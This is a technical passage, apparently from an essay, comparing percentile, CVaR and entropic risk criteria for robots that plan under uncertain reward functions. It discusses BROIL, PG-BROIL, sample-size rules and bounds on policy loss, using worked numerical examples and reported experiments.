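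Both groups study uncertain dynamics, but some of their mathematics applies to any number computed from independent draws. If x is a plan's return under a sampled reward hypothesis, the weighting formula, its peak at (k − 1)/(N − 1), the rule for raising k with N, and the effect of N and k on a fixed plan's score all stay the same. The k-th lowest of ten sampled returns is as noisy for rewards as for models, so a planner that uses the soft percentile should average that value over many separate blocks of ten.

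A planner that scores whole plans never computes new estimates from its earlier ones, so the convergence proofs are not needed for rewards. The robots' scores also do not apply to rewards, because they depend on errors in learned models and on how well 100 networks represent the real uncertainty.

The largest difference is that both methods take a low value again at every step. Suppose a route crosses ten terrains, one cell of each, and the cells' rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The sum of the ten 5th percentiles is 16.4 points below the route's mean reward. The 5th percentile of the whole route's reward is only 5.2 points below the mean, because the ten terrains are unlikely to all be bad together. The route's reward has only about a one in ten million chance of falling below the step-by-step score. A designer who sets q to 5% therefore gets a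 much more cautious robot than she intended.

### Blindness to how bad the tail is

Brown and colleagues reject the percentile criterion for their own method, partly because it ignores outcomes with probability less than q, which is dangerous where catastrophes are rare. Suppose the shortcut usually returns 2 but has a 2.3% chance of destroying the robot, for a return of −1,000. Its 5th percentile is 2, so the planner takes it. The shortcut's average return is about −21, so even a risk-neutral planner would have stayed on the road.

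The same catastrophe at a probability of 5.1% would make the percentile −1,000. The criterion therefore ignores a catastrophe if its probability is below q and lets it determine the result if its probability is above q. The soft percentile smooths this jump but can also give a rare catastrophe too little weight. With N = 10 and k = 2, a worst-case hypothesis of probability 1% determines the second-lowest return in only 0.4% of samples, so it gets less than half the weight it has in the plain average.

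This objection is serious in inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell defended risk aversion by arguing that the posterior understates catastrophes. A planner that discards the worst 5% of the posterior discards most of its information about them.

One argument for using a percentile is that the extreme tail is the least trustworthy part of a posterior, since it mostly reflects a prior that someone chose for convenience. Cutting off the lava weight at −5 gives the shortcut's return a finite lower bound but leaves its 5th percentile almost unchanged. A designer can reasonably use a percentile if she distrusts the tail because she thinks the prior exaggerates the dangers, but she should not if she thinks it understates them. She can also combine a percentile with a rule against the catastrophes she can name.

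### Safe legs that make an unsafe route

Another of Brown and colleagues' reasons is that value at risk is not a coherent risk measure. It satisfies the axioms on dominance, scaling and added constants but can violate the axiom on sums. Suppose a route has two legs. The first crosses a marsh, which loses 10 points under 4% of reward hypotheses and nothing under the rest. The second crosses gravel, which loses 10 points under a different 4%. Each leg has a 5th percentile of 0. The whole route loses 10 points under 8% of hypotheses, so its 5th percentile is −10, below the legs' sum of 0. If an engineer approved twenty such legs one by one, each with an independent 4% risk, the route would have a 56% chance of including at least one leg that loses 10 points.

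This failure matters less for a planner that always scores complete routes than for a bank that adds up the risks of its departments. The percentile of the whole route is the relevant figure for the planner, and −10 is correct. But the best plan is hard to find, because a search that improves a plan by small changes can get stuck on a poor one. If the robot can cross half as much marsh and half as much gravel, it loses 5 points under 8% of hypotheses, so its percentile is −5. That is worse than crossing only the marsh or only the gravel, each of which scores 0.

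### Finding the plan with the best percentile

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, develop percentile criteria for planners whose estimates may be wrong. Their earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, explicitly includes parameters designed by hand, as reward functions often are. Brown and colleagues cite Delage and Mannor for the result that optimising value at risk over policies is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

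Maximising the minimum return over N sampled hypotheses takes one linear program, which maximises t subject to the return being at least t under every hypothesis. Maximising the k-th smallest return is harder because the planner may ignore any k − 1 of the hypotheses and has to find the best ones to ignore. There are about 3.9 million choices when N = 100 and k = 5, and about 5 × 10^83 when N = 1,000 and k = 50.

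Hardness in general does not rule out solving particular cases, and there are several ways to do so:

- **A short list of plans.** If the robot chooses among 1,000 routes, the planner can compute each route's return under 1,000 hypotheses, sort the returns and pick the best percentile. A laptop can handle these million weighted sums easily. The result is exact for that list and sample, though a better route may be missing from the list.
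- **A normal posterior.** The percentile is then w̄·φ(ξ) − z √(φ(ξ)ᵀ Σ φ(ξ)), with z = 1.645 for q = 5%. This is the expected-minimum formula with a constant in place of γ_N. For q below 50%, standard solvers can maximise it efficiently over randomised policies as a second-order cone program, a close relative of a linear program. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) reaches the same kind of program for known dynamics and random rewards whose distribution is only partly known, under certain descriptions of that uncertainty. Other cases need whole-number variables as well, which makes them harder.
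- **Integer programming.** A yes-or-no variable for each hypothesis records whether the planner ignores it, and a constraint limits the number ignored to k − 1. This finds the exact optimum for the sample, but the solving time can grow very quickly with N.
- **Dropping hypotheses one at a time.** The planner solves the linear program for the minimum, removes one of the hypotheses that hold the solution down, and solves it again, k − 1 times in all. The final value is a valid lower limit on the plan's sampled percentile, although another plan may do better.

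Another common approach is to fix a set that contains the true parameters with probability 95% and plan against the worst case in it. That worst case is a lower bound on the 5th percentile of the return, but it can be far below it. Guo and colleagues explain that the right set would have to differ for each policy. If the posterior over reward weights is normal, the usual 95% set is an ellipsoid around the mean. With ten features, the worst case in this set for any plan is 4.3 standard deviations below the plan's mean return, while the 5th percentile is only 1.645 below. A planner that uses this set is therefore planning for roughly the 0.001th percentile.

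Even an exact search can choose the wrong option because of sampling error. Suppose the robot can also choose among ten tracks with independent normal returns, each with mean 1.3 and standard deviation 1. Their true 5th percentile is −0.35, so all of them are worse than the road. With 100 draws, each track has a 3% chance of appearing better than the road, and there is a 26% chance that at least one does. With 1,000 draws this almost never happens. More computing time therefore makes the planner's choice more accurate here, without changing the level of risk the designer asked for.

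Brown and colleagues avoid the difficult search by averaging the returns below the percentile, which brings the problem back to a single linear program.

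## Averaging over the worst fraction of samples

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) scores a plan by its average return over the worst fraction q of the posterior. If the return distribution is continuous,

CVaR_q(X) = E[X | X ≤ x_q],

where x_q is the percentile that the return falls below with probability q. With q = 5%, the planner finds the 5% of reward hypotheses under which the plan does worst and averages the plan's returns under them. At q = 100% this is the ordinary mean, and as q shrinks to zero it approaches the support boundary. CVaR never exceeds the percentile for the same q, because it averages only returns at or below it.

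Unlike the percentile, CVaR reflects how large the rare losses are. The shortcut with a 2.3% chance of destroying the robot has a 5th percentile of 2 but a 5% CVaR of about −459, so the robot stays on the road. CVaR also gives some weight to good outcomes. The cave that returns 50 under 99% of hypotheses and −1 under the rest has a 5% CVaR of 39.8, so the robot enters.

CVaR is a coherent risk measure too. The marsh and the gravel each lose 10 points under a different 4% of hypotheses, so each has a 5% CVaR of −8. Crossing half as much of both scores −5, which is better than crossing either one alone, whereas the percentile ranked it worse. With CVaR, a mixture of two plans never scores below the same weighted average of their scores, so a search that keeps making small improvements ends at the best plan.

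### A formula for finite samples

The definition as a tail average breaks down when one hypothesis straddles the boundary between the worst fraction q and the rest. This happens easily in a sample, where each of N returns has probability 1/N. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that works for any distribution:

CVaR_q(X) = max_σ { σ − (1/q) E[(σ − X)₊] }.

Here (σ − X)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold σ, or zero if it does not. Raising σ slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also increases the shortfall of every return below σ, so the subtracted term grows by the increase in σ times the probability of such a return, divided by q. The whole expression therefore increases as long as that probability is less than q. It reaches its maximum at σ = x_q, where it equals the tail average.

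For N sampled returns x₁, …, x_N, the formula becomes

max_σ { σ − (1/(qN)) Σ_i (σ − x_i)₊ }.

If qN is a whole number k, this equals the average of the k lowest returns. Otherwise, the highest return included gets only a fractional weight. With ten returns and q = 25%, qN is 2.5, so the two lowest returns count fully and the third-lowest counts half. If these three returns are −4, −1 and 0, the sample CVaR is (−4 − 1 + ½ × 0)/2.5 = −2.

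Each draw has a weight of at most 1/(qN), so the influence of a rare hypothesis has a limit that does not rise with N. Under 5% CVaR, a catastrophe with a posterior probability of 1% gets at most 20% of the weight. Under the sampled minimum, its average weight was about 10% with ten draws and almost 100% with a thousand.

### When sample CVaR is just the minimum

If qN is at most 1, sample CVaR equals the sampled minimum. Once the threshold σ passes the lowest return, raising it by another point adds one point but subtracts at least 1/(qN), which is at least 1, so the best threshold is the lowest return. Replacing the minimum with 1% CVaR therefore changes nothing if the designer keeps her 100 samples, and the same is true of 5% CVaR with 20 samples.

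The table shows the average score of the untested shortcut, whose return is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The known road scores 0.

| Criterion | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.46 | −0.51 | −1.24 | −1.85 |
| CVaR, q = 10% | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CVaR, q = 5% | 0.46 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| CVaR, q = 1% | 0.46 | −0.51 | −0.65 | −0.66 |

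All four criteria give the same value at N = 10, because none of them averages more than one return. At N = 100, the 1% CVaR still equals the minimum. Each CVaR row levels off once qN is well above 1, while the minimum keeps falling.

A planner with too few draws is less cautious than its stated q implies. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the expected minimum of n draws is at least as high as the CVaR with q = 1/n. For the shortcut with n = 10, the expected minimum is 0.46 and the CVaR is 0.25. Until N is large enough, extra draws make a CVaR planner more cautious, as they do for a planner that uses the minimum.

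Wang and Zhou deliberately use about 1/q draws, to keep some randomness in a learner that has to explore. They therefore also vary the number of samples when they test different risk levels. In one test, a player crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, knowing the reward but not the dynamics (how the ice affects its movements). The planner draws 2, 5, 10 or 100 environments from the posterior, for q = 50%, 20%, 10% and 1%, and at each step evaluates an action by its lowest value across them.

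The best of these settings depended on how hard it was to climb out of a hole. When an attempt succeeded 10% of the time, 100 draws did best. The best number was 10 at a 20% success rate, and 5 at 60% and 80%. The planner took 253 seconds of computing time with 100 draws and 34 seconds with 10. Wang and Zhou could have separated the effect of caution from that of a better estimate by keeping q fixed and raising N.

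### Why CVaR settles

As N grows with q fixed, the number of draws in the worst fraction grows in proportion. Ten times as many draws put ten times as many returns in the tail average, so the average becomes more precise instead of moving further out. It converges to CVaR_q(X) provided that the lower tail has a finite average. The approximate standard error is

SE ≈ √( (v + (1 − q)(x_q − CVaR_q)²) / (qN) ),

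where v is the variance of the returns below x_q. For a normal return with standard deviation 1 and q = 5%, this gives 0.25 at N = 100 and 0.078 at N = 1,000. The percentile is slightly easier to estimate.

The sample version is also slightly too high on average, because the planner picks σ to suit the same draws it then scores. Wang and Zhou note that the estimator is biased but converges to the right value. For the shortcut with q = 5%, the bias is about 0.05 at N = 100 and about 0.005 at N = 1,000.

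Heavy tails can slow the convergence of sample CVaR or prevent it entirely. The power-law return with exponent 2 has a 5% CVaR of −8.9, twice its 5th percentile, and its sample CVaR converges more slowly than one would expect from the standard error formula. If the exponent is 1 or less, the tail average is minus infinity and sample CVaR keeps falling as N grows, although the sample percentile still converges. A designer who follows Hadfield-Menell's suggestion of a heavy tail on the bad side therefore needs to check that the tail average is finite before relying on CVaR.

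### The decision on the shortcut

For a normal return, CVaR is the mean minus φ(z)/q standard deviations, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the percentile. This multiplier is 1.755 for q = 10% and 2.063 for q = 5%, so the shortcut's CVaR is about 0.25 at q = 10% and −0.06 at q = 5%. With enough draws, a planner set to 10% takes the shortcut and one set to 5% takes the road. The choice switches at q ≈ 5.8%, and drawing more samples doesn't change that threshold.

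At the same q, CVaR is stricter than the percentile, which still favoured the shortcut at 5%. A designer who switches from the percentile to CVaR without changing q therefore makes the robot more cautious.

Chance still matters when the sample is small. At q = 10%, the planner takes the shortcut about 90% of the time with 100 draws and almost always with 1,000. At q = 5%, where the two routes score almost the same, it takes the shortcut about half the time with 100 draws, 23% of the time with 1,000 and less than 1% of the time with 10,000. Although the planner's choice at q = 5% changes slowly, it is approaching a fixed answer, unlike the minimum, which drifts as more samples are drawn. The wrong route also scores only 0.06 points lower by the designer's own criterion.

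### BROIL

Brown and colleagues designed BROIL to maximise a blend of the mean and CVaR,

λ · E[ψ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_q[ψ],

where ψ is the plan's performance under a random reward hypothesis and λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the planner considers only the mean, and at λ = 0 only the tail. Brown and colleagues recommend choosing λ to suit the task. A vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can afford a higher λ than a car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road.

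The planner does not search over policies directly. Its unknowns are the occupancies u(s, a), the expected number of times that the robot takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less by a discount factor γ. Under each sampled reward function, the return R_i(u) is a weighted sum of these occupancies. The planner also chooses the threshold σ and a shortfall z_i for each hypothesis. With ψ equal to the return, it maximises

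λ · (1/N) Σ_i R_i(u) + (1 − λ) · (σ − (1/(qN)) Σ_i z_i)

subject to

z_i ≥ σ − R_i(u) and z_i ≥ 0 for every i,

Σ_a (I − γP_aᵀ) u^a = p₀ and u ≥ 0.

The last line ensures that the occupancies are physically possible by requiring visits to each state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. P_a contains the transition probabilities for action a, and p₀ contains the starting probabilities. The problem is linear, so a standard solver can handle it. The robot then takes action a in state s with probability u(s, a)/Σ_b u(s, b).

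This linear program has N extra unknowns for the shortfalls, but is otherwise like the one for the sampled minimum. A designer who already plans against the worst sampled reward function can therefore switch to it easily.

The performance measure ψ can be either the return itself, which Brown and colleagues call the robust objective, or the return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis, which they call the baseline regret objective.

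### Two experiments with 2,000 reward functions

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL on machine replacement, a standard robust planning problem. A factory's machines pass through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the planner either replaces parts or does nothing. The cost of replacement is normally distributed. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution with a low average but a tail that gets longer as the machine ages. There were no demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these prior distributions. With q = 1%, the CVaR was the average of the 20 worst returns.

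At λ = 1 the planner never replaced parts, because doing nothing is cheaper on average. At λ = 0 it always replaced them in the fourth stage and sometimes in the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave policies in between. Brown and colleagues report that accepting a slightly lower average return greatly improved the tail. The sampled minimum would be a poor choice here, because gamma-distributed costs have no upper limit and the worst of N draws keeps getting worse as N grows, roughly with the logarithm of N.

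The second experiment used a single demonstration in a gridworld with white and red cells. The demonstrator preferred white cells and headed for the exit, but never visited the top right of the map, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the Bayesian posterior and set q to 5%, so the tail contained 100 reward functions.

The baseline regret planner avoided red cells completely at λ = 0 and took the shortcut more readily as λ rose. With the same posterior and q, the robust planner crossed one red cell even at λ = 0. It didn't have the demonstrator as a baseline, so it also had to guard against hypotheses under which white cells carry a large penalty and red cells only a slightly larger one. Under those hypotheses, a long detour loses a lot of reward.

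Brown and colleagues compared BROIL with LPAL, which plans against the largest mismatch with the demonstrator's feature counts, and with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the feature counts without regard to risk. LPAL avoided red cells, but trying to match the demonstration's feature counts made its actions so random that it did not always leave quickly. The maximum-entropy policy was also highly random, sometimes cutting through red cells and sometimes moving away from the exit. Both versions of BROIL did significantly better across the posterior, and the baseline regret version outperformed both alternatives on average return and on CVaR.

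The comparison favours BROIL, because Brown and colleagues scored every method on the posterior that BROIL optimised for. They did this to avoid committing to one true reward function, but it means the experiment shows what BROIL gains if the posterior is right.

Neither experiment tests whether the policy stays the same as N grows, because both used 2,000 draws. The appendix varies the number of reward functions but measures only computing time. The claim that BROIL's policy settles as N grows therefore rests on the mathematics of CVaR. An experiment could test this by repeating the machine replacement problem with, for example, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 draws, using several random seeds for each.

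### Learning by trial and error

The linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities, which a robot arm doesn't have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapt BROIL to neural-network policies that learn by trial and error. The method, PG-BROIL, repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
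2. Score the recordings under each of the N reward hypotheses and average them, which gives one return per hypothesis.
3. Find the best threshold σ by trying each of the N returns.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its return under a weighted mix of the hypotheses. Those at or below σ get extra weight.

The extra scoring takes computing time but no more experience with the environment, which is often the scarcer resource.

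Suppose there are 20 equally likely hypotheses, q = 5% and λ = 0.8. BROIL's objective then gives the worst hypothesis 24% of the weight and each of the others 4%. As the policy improves under the worst hypothesis, another may become the worst.

Javed and colleagues used these settings in TrashBot, where a simulated robot collects rubbish in a white area and should stay out of the grey region around it. Since qN = 1, the CVaR was the minimum of 20 draws. A single hypothesis also filled the tail in several of their other tests. On a pole-balancing task they used seven hypotheses and q = 5%. On a navigation task the worst hypothesis had a probability of 5% and q was 4%. In the first of two tests with a robot arm, the worst hypothesis's probability and q were both 10%. These experiments therefore compare blends of the mean and the worst case, and are not evidence that averaging over a tail works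 better than taking a minimum.

They do provide a comparison that Lavaland lacked. Bayesian REX, one of the rival methods, infers the same kind of posterior from the same preferences between demonstrations but plans on the average reward. The table gives the results for TrashBot and for a second test with the robot arm, in which the arm has to reach a target near a region that never appeared in the demonstrations.

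| Method | TrashBot: pieces collected | TrashBot: steps in grey region | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Generative adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Risk-averse version of GAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Single best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior average (Bayesian REX) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
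| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The arm test closely resembles the lava problem. The posterior weight of the unknown region ranged from −1 to 1, with an average slightly above zero. A planner that used the average entered the region often, while PG-BROIL mostly went around it. In TrashBot, the posterior average gave similar weight to collecting rubbish and to merely staying in the white area. Many hypotheses gave the white area a negative weight, so caution led PG-BROIL to collect rubbish rather than just stay there.

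Javed and colleagues also tested the Atari game Boxing, where PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and the other methods scored between −15.0 and 1.7. The average reward favoured hitting the opponent and did not account for the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL optimised for doing well whether a hypothesis rewarded hitting the opponent or penalised being hit.

These margins may be a little overstated. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report results for the best λ they tried. The arm and Boxing tests used only three training runs each, and the arm's time at the target varied so much that 102.0 and 94.5 are hardly different. In another TrashBot comparison, given in an appendix, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey region. The large gap in pieces collected seems reliable, but the near-perfect avoidance of the grey region may not be.

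Training also became unstable at low λ. On the navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 was worse than the one trained with λ = 0.2 on both average return and CVaR. Javed and colleagues suspect the instability arises because a hypothesis gets all its extra weight at once when its return drops below σ.

### Entropic risk

To remove this abrupt threshold, Javed and colleagues tried the entropic risk measure,

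−(1/η) log E[exp(−ηX)].

They write α for the risk parameter η, which can be any positive number and is not a share of outcomes. Each hypothesis gets a weight proportional to its probability times exp(−ηx), where x is the plan's return under that hypothesis, so weight shifts smoothly towards bad hypotheses. The measure approaches the mean as η approaches zero, and the minimum as η grows and the weight concentrates on the worst hypothesis.

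For a finite sample, the entropic score lies between the minimum and the minimum plus (ln N)/η. With 20 draws and η = 10, it is within 0.3 points of the minimum. For the shortcut's normally distributed return, the exact score is 2 − η/2, which does not depend on N. The planner takes the shortcut if η is below 4 and there are enough draws to estimate the score.

Like the variance penalty, entropic risk depends on the units of reward. At η = 1 the shortcut scores 1.5, but if we multiply all the rewards by ten, it scores 20 − 50 = −30 and loses to the road. Unlike the variance penalty, though, entropic risk never gives a lower score to a plan that is better under every hypothesis. It also needs thinner tails than CVaR does to stay finite. For any power-law tail on the bad side, the expectation of exp(−ηX) is infinite, and the sampled score keeps falling as N grows.

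In Javed and colleagues' tests, the smooth measure gave results similar to CVaR's. On the navigation task, the robot crossed the edge of the uncertain region at λ = 0 and 0.2, whereas it stayed out with CVaR. In TrashBot, the best λ was 0.7, compared with 0.8 for CVaR. Brown and colleagues note that the original BROIL can also use entropic risk, but this requires solving a convex program instead of a linear one.

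### A stable number from the wrong tail

As the planner draws more samples, its CVaR estimate converges to the tail average of the posterior it samples from, even if that posterior is wrong. Suppose the shortcut really has a 1% chance of returning −100, but the planner's posterior omits this possibility. The true 10% CVaR is about −9.8. With a million draws, the planner will estimate it as 0.25, with a sampling error of about 0.002, and take the shortcut.

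CVaR is also more sensitive than the mean to errors in the posterior. If we measure the error by how far returns must move, on average, to turn the approximate return distribution into the true one, an error of 1 point can change the mean by at most 1 point but CVaR by up to 1/q points. That is 10 points at q = 10% and 100 points at q = 1%. The bound follows from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which divides the expected shortfall below a threshold by q.

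*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) provides a test with an approximate posterior. Its method, QVIRL, learns a joint normal distribution over Q-values (the return from taking an action and acting optimally afterwards) and derives the rewards from it. QVIRL therefore doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function, and it can learn from raw video-game images.

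They ran it on 100 random gridworlds with five short demonstrations each. These worlds are small enough that ValueWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, could draw 5,000 samples from the true posterior as a reference. They also tested AVRIL, an older approximation that was badly overconfident. From each posterior they derived one policy that maximised the mean return and another that maximised 10% CVaR, then scored all the policies on the reference posterior and on the true reward. A random policy scores 0, and the best possible policy under the true reward scores 100.

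| Posterior used for planning | Planner maximises | Mean on reference posterior | 10% CVaR on reference posterior | Return under true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | mean | 112.1 | 59.9 | 75.4 |
| ValueWalk | CVaR | 107.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | mean | 106.4 | 49.0 | 70.8 |
| QVIRL | CVaR | 89.6 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | mean | 5.4 | −86.3 | −22.2 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 27.1 | 14.0 | 36.7 |

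With QVIRL's posterior, planning for the tail lowered mean return by 16.8 points and improved the tail by only 0.7. With the reference posterior, it lowered mean return by 4.4 points and improved the tail by 2.2. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL probably represents the tail less faithfully than the mean. The difference between the two tail improvements is weak evidence for this, because both improvements are smaller than the standard errors of the scores. The gap between the two CVaR planners, 62.1 against 49.7, and QVIRL's large loss of mean return are stronger evidence.

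An ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the problem. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained a state's true reward 90.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% for AVRIL's. But each interval covers only one state, and the tail of a route's return depends on how often many states have low rewards together.

The AVRIL results complicate the lesson, because AVRIL had by far the worst posterior and gained the most from planning for CVaR. Its return under the true reward rose from −22.2 to 36.7. Caution can apparently protect a planner from some errors in a posterior even when the tail is unreliable, but AVRIL's return was still far below that of a planner with a better posterior and no caution.

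### As evidence accumulates

More evidence about the designer changes CVaR, as it should. Wang and Zhou work out how fast for a planner with known rewards and uncertain dynamics. With n observations, the pessimistic value of a fixed policy lies below its true value by an average amount proportional to

(φ(z)/q) · s/√n,

where s measures how strongly the uncertain quantities affect the return. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the pessimism. They checked the result on the frozen lake with between 10,000 and a million observed moves, drawing 5,000 environments from the posterior each time. The errors came to follow the predicted normal distribution as the data grew.

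The same calculation applies to a return under uncertain rewards if its posterior is close to normal and narrows as 1/√n. The multiplier φ(z)/q is 2.063 or 1.755, as in the shortcut example, while the multiplier for the sampled minimum is γ_N. The sampled minimum also becomes less pessimistic with more data, but raising N at the same time offsets some of this effect.

Wang and Zhou's result requires every action the policy uses to keep a steady share of the observations. Likewise, adding reward functions written for maps without lava makes a CVaR planner less cautious about dirt but not about lava.

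Caution can also keep a learner from gathering the evidence it needs. Wang and Zhou tested this in a simpler problem with uncertain rewards, where a learner repeatedly picks one of ten options. Each option's expected reward is a weighted sum of three observed features, and the learner has a normal posterior over the weights, much like a reward planner. They measured how much total reward the learner lost compared with always choosing the best option.

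At q = 50% and q = 20%, the learner lost less than Thompson sampling, a standard method that acts on a single posterior draw. At q = 10%, it had lost the least until about round 50,000 but had lost the most by round 200,000, because it kept choosing options it already knew to be fairly safe and learned too little about the rest.

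## How many samples a chosen risk level needs

A designer who uses a percentile or CVaR sets two numbers. The tail fraction q determines how cautious the robot is, and the sample count N determines how precisely the planner estimates each plan's score. Under the maximin rule, N determines both. Once q is fixed, choosing N is an ordinary statistical problem, which means finding how many draws the planner needs before its estimate is unlikely to be too optimistic.

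### The 59-sample rule

The sampled minimum is valid as a cautious estimate of a percentile. Suppose the designer wants to know the 5th percentile of a plan's return, x_q, but can only draw samples. The minimum of N independent draws lies above x_q only if every draw does, which has probability 0.95^N. This is 5.1% for 58 draws and 4.8% for 59, so the minimum of 59 draws is no higher than the 5th percentile with 95% confidence, whatever the shape of the posterior. This confidence level means that if 100 planners each draw 59 samples independently, about 95 will get a minimum at or below x_q.

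Statisticians call such a bound a tolerance limit, and in 1941 Samuel Wilks published a paper on the sample sizes it needs. Nuclear engineers use his method to decide how many times to run a slow reactor simulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, give 59 runs if the most extreme result serves as the bound, 93 for the second most extreme and 124 for the third. Their bound is on high values, but the mathematics is the same for low returns.

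The general rule follows from counting. The k-th smallest return lies above x_q only if fewer than k of the N draws fall below x_q, so

P(k-th smallest > x_q) = Σ_{i=0}^{k−1} C(N, i) q^i (1 − q)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. For 95% confidence, the planner uses the largest k that keeps this probability at or below 5%. The table applies the rule to the untested shortcut, whose true 5th percentile is 0.36.

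| Draws (N) | Rank used (k) | Average posterior share below that return | Average bound | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 1.7% | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 93 | 2 | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.48 |
| 124 | 3 | 2.4% | −0.03 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% | 0.23 | −1.24 |
| 10,000 | 464 | 4.6% | 0.32 | −1.85 |

All five bounds have 95% confidence. With more draws, the planner can use a higher rank, and the bound rises towards the percentile. If it keeps using the minimum, extra draws only increase its confidence in a bound that was already low enough. The shortcut's bound is usually below the known road's score of 0 with 59 draws, and usually above it with 1,000. Kirkpatrick's 1977 tables also limit the error on the other side, by giving sample sizes that keep the share within a chosen margin of the target.

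The minimum of 59 draws is valid but noisy. In a test with 3,500 runs of a nuclear safety calculation, Lee and co-authors (2014) found that a limit based on the single most extreme run varied as much as the uncertainty it was meant to describe. They recommend basing the limit on the third most extreme run or a less extreme one. Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, object that the procedure is not repeatable, because repeating it gives a more extreme limit half the time. An engineer who repeats the procedure and reports the most favourable result also loses the guarantee. With ten attempts, there is a 39% chance that at least one minimum of 59 draws lies above the percentile.

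### A bound on policy loss

Brown and Niekum use this kind of limit to bound a robot's policy loss under a posterior over reward functions. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. Under each one, subtract the return of the robot's policy from the best return available. This difference is the policy loss.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at rank ⌈N(1 − q) + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½⌉, where z = 1.645 for 95% confidence and the brackets mean rounding up.

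The method sets the risk level with q and, separately, the confidence with z. With q = 5% and 495 draws, it reports the 18th largest loss, while a plain estimate of the percentile would use about the 25th largest.

The formula in step 4 uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. Brown and Niekum (2017) note in a companion paper, *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, that the approximation error disappears as N grows. The formula also wrongly counts the case where exactly j losses lie below the percentile. In that case, the j-th smallest loss is itself below the percentile, so it is not an upper bound. This makes little difference at N = 495, where the true confidence is about 94%. At N = 30, the formula selects the largest loss for a nominal confidence of 95%, but the true confidence is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. A computer can evaluate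 the exact binomial sum instantly, so the approximation is unnecessary.

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random gridworlds with eight types of terrain. In one test, the robot learned its policy with an algorithm by Abbeel and Ng. The bound for q = 5% averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire averaged 142.6 and 47.5, and would have required 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. But the earlier bound does not rely on a posterior, and the conditions favoured the new one because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior.

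When the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time, the results depended on c, the constant that sets how reliable she is assumed to be. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds. At c = 50, the method treated her mistakes as deliberate choices, and the bound was often lower than the true loss. Drawing more samples would not have fixed this, because the 95% confidence covers only sampling error.

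A simulated driving task shows what the bound adds to a worst case over all reward functions. The method had to rank three policies using one demonstration of safe driving. The table gives an upper bound on each policy's loss, so lower is better.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound at q = 5% | Bound over all reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
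| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The safe driver ranks last under the worst case over all reward functions, because this measure penalises the largest difference from the demonstration in any feature, and the safe driver used the lanes differently.

### Choosing a plan on the same draws

These guarantees apply to a policy fixed before the samples are drawn. Brown and Niekum also use their bound to improve a policy. They start with the policy that suits the most likely reward function, try changing the action in each state, and keep the change that lowers the bound most, repeating this until no change lowers it further. In a small gridworld, this produced a policy that avoided the risky red cells. But the search tends to select policies that do badly under reward functions that happen to be missing from the sample, so the final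 bound no longer has 95% confidence.

Suppose a planner compares ten plans with independent, identically distributed returns and picks the one with the highest minimum over the same 59 draws. Each plan has a 4.8% chance that its minimum lies above its own 5th percentile. If this happens to any plan, the planner will pick one whose minimum is too high. The chance that it overrates its choice is therefore 39%, the same as for the engineer with ten attempts, and the confidence falls from 95% to 61%.

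### The scenario theorem

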